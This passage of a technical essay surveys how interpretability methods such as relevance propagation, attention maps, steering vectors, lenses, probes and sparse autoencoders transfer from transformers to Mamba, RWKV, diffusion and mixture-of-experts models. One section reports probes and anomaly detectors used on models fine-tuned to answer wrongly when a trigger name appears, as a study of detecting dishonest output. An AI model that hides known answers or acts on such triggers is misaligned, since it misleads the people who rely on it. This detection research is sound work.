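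Both methods preserve the total, but Arras and colleagues assign the gate no credit, while contextual decomposition can credit a phrase for its effect through the gate. The LSTM's equations therefore did not determine how to divide a product, and the researchers had to choose. Singh, Murdoch and Yu soon added rules for convolutional networks to contextual decomposition, and in 2024 Hsu and colleagues extended it to transformers and used it to find circuits. The split into β and γ stayed the same, but each new kind of layer needed its own rule for carrying the split forward.

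### Attention and normalisation in transformers

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the transformer to find which attention heads mattered. It stopped the backward pass at the heads rather than continuing to the input words. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues propagated relevance all the way back to the input and checked which components changed its total along the way.

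They started from Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by its gradient and runs unchanged on a transformer. It can be read as LRP with a default rule for every component. Under that reading, conservation fails in the attention heads and in LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size.

An attention head computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$. The basic rule would suit this sum if the attention weights $p_{ij}$ were fixed, but the head also computes them from the inputs. The gradient therefore includes the inputs' effect on the weights as well as their direct effect on the sum, so the total relevance changes whenever the scores that determine the weights vary together with the inputs.

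LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. For this layer, Ali and colleagues derived

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about 0.001% of the relevance survives.

For example, LayerNorm turns the inputs 1 and 3 into −1 and 1, and it does the same to 1 and 4. A small change to either input doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero and all relevance is lost. If we instead hold the standard deviation constant at 1, the second output is half the difference between the inputs. With that output as the network's score, the inputs 1 and 3 receive relevances of −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the score of 1.

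Ali and colleagues repaired both components in this way. They treated the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator as constants during the backward pass, which takes one `detach` command at each place in the code, and then ran ordinary Gradient × Input. To test the result, they started with an empty input and added the pieces back, most relevant first. The table gives the area under the curve of the model's probability for the correct class, so higher is better.

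| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | BACE molecules | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention repaired | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm repaired | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both repaired | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

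The version with both repairs was best on these four data sets and on five others, and most of the gain came from the LayerNorm repair. The MNIST column shows that conservation and accuracy are different. On that data set, the sums of the Gradient × Input scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, a severe failure of conservation, yet the method ranked the pieces of a digit nearly as well as the repaired version.

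Later work revised these rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only inside attention blocks and left out the activation layers elsewhere. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, passes relevance through the attention weights instead of holding them constant, and divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to forecasting models and uses the average size of the relevance to estimate how strongly one variable influences another.

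Other recent work questions the transformer rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that they do not attribute relevance to word positions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares the rules with the more direct test of removing one input at a time. Eight years after the transformer appeared, researchers had versions of LRP that ran on it but had not agreed on which was right.

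### Three repairs for Mamba

Mamba appeared in December 2023, and LRP was adapted to it much sooner. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) followed the procedure from 2022. They started from Gradient × Input, found three components where the total relevance changes, and repaired them.

One was the SiLU activation function, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, where the sigmoid σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 1 the output is 0.73, but Gradient × Input assigns the input a relevance of 0.93. Holding σ(x) constant when computing the gradient brings the relevance back to 0.73.

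Another was the state-space layer itself,

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

which computes $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, much as an attention head computes its weights. Holding them constant leaves a linear recurrence, in which conservation holds.

The last was a gate that multiplies the layer's output $z_A$ by a second signal $z_B$ and so doubles the relevance, as in the LSTM. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the product with

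$$y = \tfrac{1}{2} z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}[z_A z_B]_{\text{constant}},$$

which has the same value but half the gradient. They also tried holding just one factor constant, which is close to the LSTM rule of Arras and colleagues, and found that their new rule worked better.

They tested the method on language models and on Vim-S, an image classifier built from Mamba layers. They removed parts of each image in order from most to least relevant, and again in the reverse order, then measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger gap is better.

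| Method on Vim-S | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | −0.001 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.217 |
| LRP with the older normalisation rule only | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP without the state-space repair | 0.144 |
| MambaLRP without the gate repair | 4.022 |
| MambaLRP without the SiLU repair | 4.618 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |

The state-space repair mattered most. Without it, MambaLRP did worse than the simpler version of LRP, so a partial rebuilding may be worse than a crude one, although the two methods also treat convolutions differently. The full method takes about as long as Gradient × Input. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced MambaLRP, but the method led by a large margin and also had the highest score on the language tasks.

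### Attention maps without attention heads

After several layers of attention, each position's vector already mixes information from many words, so the attention weights in a late layer say little about the original input. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to track this mixing. As Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, describe it, rollout averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix I to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

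$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \text{mean}_{\text{heads}}\, A^{(l)}, \qquad \text{rollout} = \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)}.$$

Consider two positions and two identical layers. Position 1 gives half its attention to itself and half to position 2, while position 2 attends only to itself. After adding I and rescaling the rows to sum to 1,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.25\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5625 & 0.4375\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

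Position 2 therefore accounts for about 44% of position 1's final vector, although it supplies only 25% in each layer.

Rollout counts all heads equally and ignores the final classifier, so its map is the same for every class. It did poorly in the transformer tests of Ali and colleagues, as the first table shows. A popular successor multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and discards negative values. Cui and colleagues keep the negative values, which helps separate two animals in one picture. If the picture has only one object, their method fails unless the analyst supplies a second class for contrast.

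Mamba has no attention weights to multiply. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived a substitute by writing out the state-space recurrence from the beginning of the sequence. For a single channel, each output is a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs,

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\Big)\bar{B}_j.$$

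Here $\bar{B}_j$ controls how much of input j enters the state, the product of the $\bar{A}_k$ determines how much of it remains at position i, and $C_i$ controls how much the layer reads out. Suppose the state is a single number, every $\bar{B}$ and C is 1, $\bar{A}_2$ is 0.9 and $\bar{A}_3$ is 0.5. In the third output, the first input then has a weight of 0.45, the second 0.5 and the third 1.

The formula is exact, so the matrix describes the state-space layer itself, but not the convolution and gate around it. Unlike the weights in a transformer's attention matrix, its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. There are also far more matrices, because each channel has its own. Vision-Mamba-Tiny has 384 channels per layer, compared with three heads in a transformer of similar size. In older state-space models, whose parameters don't depend on the input, the matrix would be the same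 for every input, so it would explain little about any particular one.

With these matrices, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf could apply rollout by averaging over channels instead of heads. They also adapted a transformer method that combines gradients with LRP scores, replacing the LRP scores with the hidden attention matrices because the matrices gave better maps. They tested both methods on ImageNet pictures. For the deletion tests, the table shows the area under the model's accuracy curve as they removed pixels.

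| Test | Rollout: Mamba | Rollout: transformer | Gradient-weighted: Mamba | Gradient-weighted: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | 18.8 | 20.6 | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| Least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) | 41.9 | 43.5 | 39.6 | 48.1 |
| Pixels correctly assigned to object or background | 71.0% | 66.8% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Rollout was roughly as useful on Mamba as on the transformer, but the gradient-weighted method was less accurate on Mamba. The scores in the deletion rows depend on both the quality of the map and the model's sensitivity to missing patches. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf suspected that Mamba was more sensitive, and cautioned against using the scores to call one model more explainable than another. The Vim-S test by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compares methods on a single model. In that test, Mamba's rollout scored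 2.427 and the gradient-weighted version 2.676, both much better than integrated gradients but much worse than MambaLRP.

### Refutation or cost

LRP and attention maps both carried over to new architectures, even though they are tied to a model's structure. This is still consistent with a weaker version of the access explanation, in which a method's access requirements determine how much work it takes to carry it over. Gradient × Input ran on transformers and Mamba as soon as they existed. For LRP, someone had to find the components where the old rules failed, then derive and test new ones.

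This weaker version could become impossible to refute, because one can always say that somebody did the work needed for a method to survive. But it does predict that new derivations should be needed mainly for new components, and that an architecture made of familiar parts should take little work. The record fits this fairly well. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reused the normalisation rule from 2022 and expect their gate rule to work for other recent designs with similar gates. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes reuse further with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to the elementary operations that software records when it runs a network, so a new architecture that only rearranges known operations would need no new rules. The paper calls this approach "model-agnostic", but it needs the network's full computation graph, which is much more access than a black-box method has.

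Modified gradients also reduced the work of rebuilding LRP for each architecture. Bach and colleagues presented LRP as an alternative to derivatives, but analysts can compute one form of AttnLRP, MambaLRP, and the version by Ali and colleagues as Gradient × Input with a few changes to the backward pass. Any component without a special rule gets its ordinary gradient, so the program will often run on a new architecture immediately, though it may badly violate conservation. LRP still does not count as a gradient method under the access levels, because the analyst has to find each normalisation layer or gate in the code, and someone has to work out what to hold constant there.

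Similar corrections are also used outside attribution. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses LibraGrad, which removes or rescales some backward paths, to find circuits in vision transformers. The circuits accounted for 74.2% of one model's behaviour without the gradient correction and 94.1% with it.

Access requirements do not explain who was willing to do the work of rebuilding these methods. Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote the original LRP paper and the papers described here that adapted LRP to LSTMs, transformers and Mamba. Ameen Ali and Lior Wolf worked on both the 2022 transformer rules and Mamba's hidden attention. A method that took just as much work to adapt might have disappeared if its inventors had moved on to other subjects.

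Good theory only partly explains why researchers rebuild a method for new architectures. Conservation let them locate the faulty component in each new architecture, which supports the view that methods with a general theory are worth rebuilding. But researchers also rebuilt rollout within months of Mamba's release, though its basis is much weaker, since it assumes that information mixes linearly and that all heads matter equally. The access and theory explanations both predict that a method with weak theory that depends on a model's structure will fall out of use.

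Methods that needed no adaptation performed poorly, which gave researchers a more practical reason to rebuild relevance propagation and attention maps for each architecture. On Vim-S, for example, Gradient × Input ranked the parts of a picture no better than chance.

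## Transformer analysis tools tried on Mamba, RWKV and other designs

Methods that read activations or add something to them transferred to Mamba better than Gradient × Input did. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated three transformer experiments on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent model without standard attention. They wanted to know whether transformer research would stay useful if future systems had a different architecture.

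Paulo and colleagues compared models of similar size. Mamba 2.8b and the transformer BTLM-3b were trained on the same dataset, so differences between them are less likely to come from the data. RWKV-v5 7b and Llama-2-7b-chat are less closely matched. Paulo and colleagues gave the other three models the same chat training, but Llama 2 already had its own.

### Steering with mean differences

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the usual ways of finding one. Activation addition runs the model on a single pair of contrasting prompts, subtracts one activation from the other at a chosen layer, and adds the result at one token position. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the difference over many pairs and adds it at every position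 while the model generates text. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and z is the behaviour,

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z], \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + m\, v_\ell,$$

where the multiplier m sets the sign and strength. If the average activation is (2, 5) with the behaviour and (1, 5) without it, the steering vector is (1, 0), and m = 2 turns an activation of (0, 3) into (2, 3).

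Paulo and colleagues used an existing set of multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including survival instinct, hallucination and sycophancy. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. They paired prompts that contained the same question but opposite answers, A or B, and recorded the activations at the answer letter. They steered each model with multipliers from −3 to 3 and measured the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

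CAA worked on both recurrent models without any change to its definition. The largest change in probability was about 0.15 on Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 on BTLM, for hallucination. These figures come from whichever layer gave the strongest effect, usually one in the middle of the network, so they overstate the effect at a typical layer in both models. Steering hardly affected sycophancy or refusal in models of this size. In the larger models, it affected those two behaviours less in RWKV than in Llama 2. However, RWKV responded more steadily than Llama 2, where a larger multiplier did not always have a larger effect.

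Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent state, which transformers lack. Paulo and colleagues computed the same mean difference for this state, and adding it changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. In one demonstration, they subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French" and added half the difference just before RWKV's response. RWKV then produced a story in French about a dog. Steering both the state and the residual stream had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects, possibly because changing the residual stream already alters the state. The measured effects do not support Paulo and colleagues' expectation that the compressed state would make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers.

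Another steering method could not have moved to Mamba as easily, because it needs attention heads and Mamba has none. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes the method as training a probe on every attention head, keeping the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adding a mean difference only at those heads. CAA also adds mean differences to activations, so the access requirement is the main reason that CAA's definition still applies to Mamba and this method's does not.

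### The logit lens and the tuned lens

At the end of a transformer, a normalisation step and an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turn the last residual vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because each layer only adds an update $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ to the residual stream, the final logits can be written in terms of the vector at any earlier layer:

$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U.$$

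The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, leaves out the sum and so shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U.$$

Suppose a model knows only the words "cat" and "dog", and the two entries of its residual vector are their logits. If we ignore normalisation, a vector of (3, 1) halfway through the network gives "cat" a probability of 88%. If the remaining layers then add (−1, 3), the final vector is (2, 4) and "dog" has 88%.

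Nothing in training makes the middle layers readable in this way. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which uses the logit lens to study how models choose between writing systems, warns that its readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. It therefore uses only the last ten layers and does not treat the readings as direct causal evidence. Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to reduce the problem. It inserts a learned translator for each layer,

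$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

and trains $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the prediction resembles that of the final layer. If some layer stored the logits of "cat" and "dog" in reverse order, the translator could learn to swap them back.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3b, and compared them with lenses for the Pythia transformers. All these models were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. They measured each lens's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens its prediction is spread over, so lower is better. On the recurrent models, as on transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

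In the early layers, Mamba's logit lens had much higher perplexity than RWKV's. At every model size, Mamba's tuned lens also had higher perplexity than the other models' at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to tied embeddings, meaning that these Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores. Early in the network, the residual vector is still close to the embedding of the input token, so the lens returns that token instead of predicting the next one. Transformers can also have tied embeddings, so the mismatch has little to do with Mamba's lack of attention.

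### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

The third experiment tested whether probes can find a correct answer that a model does not give. Mallen and Belrose had fine-tuned transformers to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob". Paulo and colleagues did the same with Mamba 2.8b and BTLM, producing eleven versions of each model for tasks such as arithmetic, science questions and judging sentiment. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice".

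They trained probes on the residual stream using only easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob. This resembles a problem in supervising advanced AI, where people can check a model's honesty on easy questions but need to know whether it is honest on hard ones. The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

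| Probe | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CCS (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CRC (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CCS, trained on all contexts | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CRC, trained on all contexts | 0.69 | 0.66 |

A contrast pair is one question written twice, once with each of its two possible answers. CCS and CRC look for a direction that separates the two halves of such pairs without using the correct answers. The paper's summary table lists 0.52 for BTLM's probe on contrast pairs, but the scores for the eleven tasks average 0.71, so 0.52 is probably an error.

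All six kinds of probe averaged above 0.70 on Mamba when trained on Alice's easy questions, but scores varied widely between tasks. On sentiment, these probes scored 0.97 or 0.98. On addition, Mamba's own answers to Bob's hard questions scored 0.31, worse than chance, while the difference-in-means probe scored 0.73. On modular addition and squaring, every probe was close to chance. Mamba had little knowledge of modular addition for the probes to detect, since it scored only 0.59 even with Alice in the prompt.

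Paulo and colleagues also combined the probe outputs from all layers into an anomaly detector. It learns the typical outputs on Alice's easy questions and flags questions whose outputs are far from these. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM. The detector did slightly worse on Mamba, while the probes did slightly better. Because the study used only one base model of each kind, neither difference is good evidence about the architectures.

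### Why the shared residual stream weakens the test

Paulo and colleagues concluded that the methods largely work "out-of-the-box" on these recurrent models. The access explanation predicts this, because all three methods need only to read or change activations. But Paulo and colleagues also pointed out that the tuned lens depends on the pre-norm residual block, a transformer feature that Mamba and RWKV share. In this block, the layer normalises its input, computes an update and adds it to the running vector. The original 2017 transformer normalised after the addition instead, and Paulo and colleagues thought it unclear whether the lens makes sense there, so the lens may suit Mamba better than it suits the original transformer.

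The lenses therefore need a readable activation at layer ℓ that is the same size as the final one and that later layers add to. The two-layer LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues found the number units has a readable activation at each layer, but its second layer computes a new vector instead of adding to the first. An analyst could still train a classifier to predict words from the first layer, but the logit lens would not be justified, because there would be no later updates to leave out.

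For this reason, the lenses' success on Mamba and RWKV barely favours the access explanation over the view that they carried over because the new designs resemble transformers in the respect that mattered. We would expect success under either view. Testing a network with readable activations but no residual stream would distinguish the two better. Giulianelli and colleagues had already used probes successfully on such a network, the same LSTM, in 2018. The evidence for the access explanation is therefore strongest for probes and weakest for the logit lens. CAA is in between, because an experimenter can add a vector to any layer, but all four models in the steering test had a residual stream.

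Paulo and colleagues showed that three methods with modest access requirements carried over. They did not test methods that trace circuits, which are usually described in terms of a model's components, so it remains open how well methods with higher requirements would have done.

### Sparse autoencoders on a transformer and on Mamba

A sparse autoencoder needs only a supply of activations to learn from. It computes features f from an activation x and then rebuilds x from them:

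$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f.$$

Training minimises the error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the total size of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero, and people can often recognise what makes a feature active, such as a kind of punctuation or a topic. Neither formula refers to how the network computed x.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used such autoencoders to test whether a transformer and Mamba learn similar features. They chose two small models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, with the same tokenizer, training data and residual stream size (768 numbers), and trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features after each layer. For every Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens. They ran the same search on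 a second Pythia model, trained from a different random seed, and on a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

| Where they searched for the best match | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Same Pythia, autoencoders retrained | 0.81 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 appears even when only the autoencoder changes. Retraining Pythia lowers the average by a further 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. The comparison may slightly favour Mamba, because searching its 24 layers gives a better chance of a high match than searching Pythia's 12. But the number of candidates can't explain much of the similarity, because Wang and colleagues found almost none when they compared individual neurons in Pythia with the nearest equivalent in Mamba, which has hardly any counterpart to those neurons.

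Most features with correlations near 1 were simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. The high average is therefore better evidence that the models recognise the same words than that they represent complicated ideas similarly. Wang and colleagues add that autoencoders capture only some of a model's features, and that the ones they miss may differ more between the models. Repeating the analysis on RWKV gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations.

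The study also shows that "layer" means something different in each architecture. A transformer layer has one part that moves information between positions and another that processes each position separately. A Mamba block combines the two, so Mamba-130M has twice as many layers as Pythia-160M. Features from layer 4 of Pythia tended to match features from around layer 8 of Mamba, so comparing the models at the same layer number would mean comparing different stages of the computation.

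The right position to read can also shift by one token. When token B follows token A in a text and A appears again later, both models tend to predict B. To find where Mamba stores B, Wang and colleagues replaced single activations with ones from a text that had a different token in B's place. Replacing the input to layer 17's recurrent state at B's own position changed B's logit by at most 0.01, while replacing it one position later lowered the logit by 9 to 17. Mamba has a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state, and B's information enters the state one token late. Someone who looked for B in the state update at B's own position would conclude that Mamba had not stored it. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists how recurrent states store information, and how to trace causes through their updates, among the questions that work on transformers has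 not addressed.

### Diffusion language models and the choice of time step

A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many passes through the network, called denoising steps. It can fill several positions at once and in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right. Diffusion language models often use a transformer, so trying transformer analysis tools on them tests whether the tools carry over to a new way of generating text more than to new kinds of layers. Each activation depends on the denoising step as well as the layer and position.

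Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and described the transfer as "not plug-and-play". An autoencoder could learn from positions that were still masked or from those already filled in, so they trained one of each kind. To steer the models, they added a feature's direction at every denoising step, and had to choose whether to add it at all positions or only the masked ones. The autoencoder's formulas carried over unchanged, but the published recipe for using it did not settle these choices.

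Replacing an activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy normally makes a model's predictions worse, but in the early layers of the diffusion models it sometimes improved them. Steering also tended to be more effective in the diffusion models than in ordinary language models. On a score that combines the strength of the intended concept with fluency, Dream reached 0.38 at the deepest layer tested, against −0.02 for Qwen, an ordinary language model of the same size, though Qwen was ahead at one middle layer (0.14 against 0.11). The experimenters used the same range of strengths for both, but the diffusion models received the addition at each of 30 steps, so it is unclear whether steering worked better because of better features or more intervention.

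Of the two diffusion models, LLaDA is more independent of earlier designs. *Balance-Aware Pivot Selection for Parallel Diffusion LLM Decoding* (2026) notes that LLaDA was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, while Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model. Success on Dream may partly reflect what it inherited from that model, so LLaDA is the cleaner test. At the second-deepest layer, steering scored 0.20 on LLaDA and 0.04 on a LLaMA model of the same size.

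In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) examined when a diffusion model's output is determined during generation. They trained sparse autoencoders on Dream, LLaDA and the 124-million-parameter models MDLM and SEDD, using a version of the logit lens to help choose the layers. Activations shift as masks are removed, so they drew training examples from all stages of denoising. In MDLM, topic features completed half their growth after 2% of the steps, and sentiment features after 23%. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter, which the researchers suspect results from its earlier left-to-right training.

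Steering methods borrowed from left-to-right models push equally hard at every step. Zhou and colleagues found that this lowers the quality of the text, because much of the push comes before the attribute has started to form or after the model has settled it. Their alternative divides the process into blocks and measures the share $f_b$ of an attribute's growth that falls in each. The strength in block b is then proportional to

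$$w_b = \frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}.$$

For topic in MDLM's deepest layer, the first of eight blocks contains 71% of the growth and so has a weight of 1. If the other seven shared the rest equally, each would have a weight of about 0.06. In tests on the four models, this schedule balanced control and quality better than equal strength throughout. The older methods could run without it, but the text would be somewhat worse.

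The step matters less in some uses. *SHIFT* (2026) steers transformers that turn noise into pictures over several steps, using mean differences between prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Its method allows a separate vector for each step, but in practice it computes one at the first step and reuses it for the rest.

Similar architectures did not guarantee similar features. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data but different training objectives, and the average similarity of their features was 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.23 for MDLM and Dream, which have related objectives but differ in architecture and greatly in size. The autoencoders ran on all three models, but the features found in one model poorly predicted those in another.

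### Experts, repeated blocks and hybrids

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model still has a residual stream, so steering vectors, lenses and autoencoders can run on it, but a neuron in an expert is inactive on every token that the router sends only to other experts.

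Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared these models with ordinary ones using k-sparse probing, in which a probe can use only k neurons. If a few neurons are enough to detect a concept, they probably respond to little else. Neurons inside experts were consistently less likely than those in ordinary models to respond to several unrelated things, and the gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts. Herbst and colleagues then analysed whole experts. After automatically interpreting hundreds of them, they concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code, rather than in broad subjects like biology. The probe was an old method that needed no new definition, but analysing whole experts depends on the model having them, much as the study of attention heads depends on the structure of the transformer.

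In mixture-of-experts models, the results of changing activations are harder to interpret than the results of reading them. Barez and colleagues point out that replacing an activation in one layer may cause routers in later layers to choose different experts. The change in output then mixes the replaced activation's own effect with the effects of the new routing. Circuits are also harder to find, because a layer can have from 8 to more than 256 experts and the number of possible routes through the model is very large.

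In a model that reuses its layers, "layer" can mean either a set of weights or a step in the computation. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studies Huginn, a transformer that passes its activations through the same block repeatedly. A block of four layers that runs eight times would have 32 places to read activations but only four sets of weights. The logit lens can be used at all 32, whereas a tuned lens would need either four trained translators or 32. The paper also tries a "coda lens", which sends an intermediate activation through Huginn's own final two transformer blocks before the unembedding matrix. This lens is more expressive than the logit lens, but it requires a model with a separate final section like Huginn's.

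Hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, have been studied less. Paulo and colleagues left out the hybrid StripedHyena 7B because they did not count a model with attention layers as a recurrent network. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes the hybrid Zamba2 alongside two transformers and two versions of Mamba. In all five, it measures the average effect on the output of intervening at different places inside the model.

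Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and evaluations of circuit analysis to state-space or vision-language models "with varying success", and infer only that at least a few techniques can transfer. They also note that many studies judge a model's behaviour by its predicted next token, for instance "yes" or "no" after a harmful request. An analyst can read activations just as easily in a diffusion model that fills in several positions at once, but has to decide which output to measure before running the experiment.

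## Influence functions and the explanation from statistics

Linear probes and mean-difference steering vectors, two of the tools that moved to Mamba most easily, are also simple statistical methods. According to the statistical explanation, this is why they carried over, and their low access requirements matter only because methods with such requirements tend to be general statistical methods.

The best case for this view is historical. Regression goes back to the early nineteenth century, canonical correlation to 1936, and robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual observations can distort an estimate, to the 1960s. None of these methods depends on layers or gates, because their theorems are about tables of numbers. The activations of one layer over a thousand inputs form such a table, whether the layer belongs to an LSTM or to Mamba. The theorems therefore still apply when an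 analyst moves to a new architecture, and they give the analyst a reason to trust the results.

But a method that accepts any table of numbers also requires little access, so we can't tell from probes which of these two properties let them carry over to new architectures. Influence functions are a better test because they have a long-established theory whose assumptions deep networks violate. If researchers kept using influence functions because of that theory, we would expect them to have stopped once they knew about the violations.

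### From robust statistics to neural networks

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Hampel developed the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and around 1980 Cook and Weisberg used it to find data points with an unusual effect on a regression. Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

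Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R(\theta)$, the average loss over n examples. If one example z, whose own loss is $L(z,\theta)$, gets extra weight ε, the minimum moves to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\,\big[R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)\big].$$

At the new minimum, the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero. Approximating the gradient by a linear function around $\hat\theta$ and solving for the shift gives

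$$\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n. By the chain rule, the influence of z on the loss for a test example is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

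An example tends to have a large influence if the model fits it badly, because its gradient is then large. Its influence is also larger if the other examples do little to constrain the parameters in the direction of that gradient.

A regression through the origin, y = θx, with loss ½(y − θx)² and three data points, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 5), has a best slope of 2. The gradient for (2, 5) is −2 × (5 − 4) = −2, and H is the average of x², which is 3. The estimated effect of removing this point is therefore ⅓ × ⅓ × (−2), or −0.22. Refitting the other two points gives a slope of 1.6, a change of −0.40. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because one point out of three is a lot to remove. If the data contain 100 copies of each point, the estimated effect of removing one copy of (2, 5) is −0.00222 and the true change is −0.00223.

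The formula contains a loss, some parameters and their derivatives, but doesn't depend on any particular kind of layer. For a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never construct it in full. Instead, they use products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Influence functions therefore need roughly the same access as gradient methods, plus the training data. Many developers who publish a model's weights keep its training data private, but this limit is unrelated to the model's architecture.

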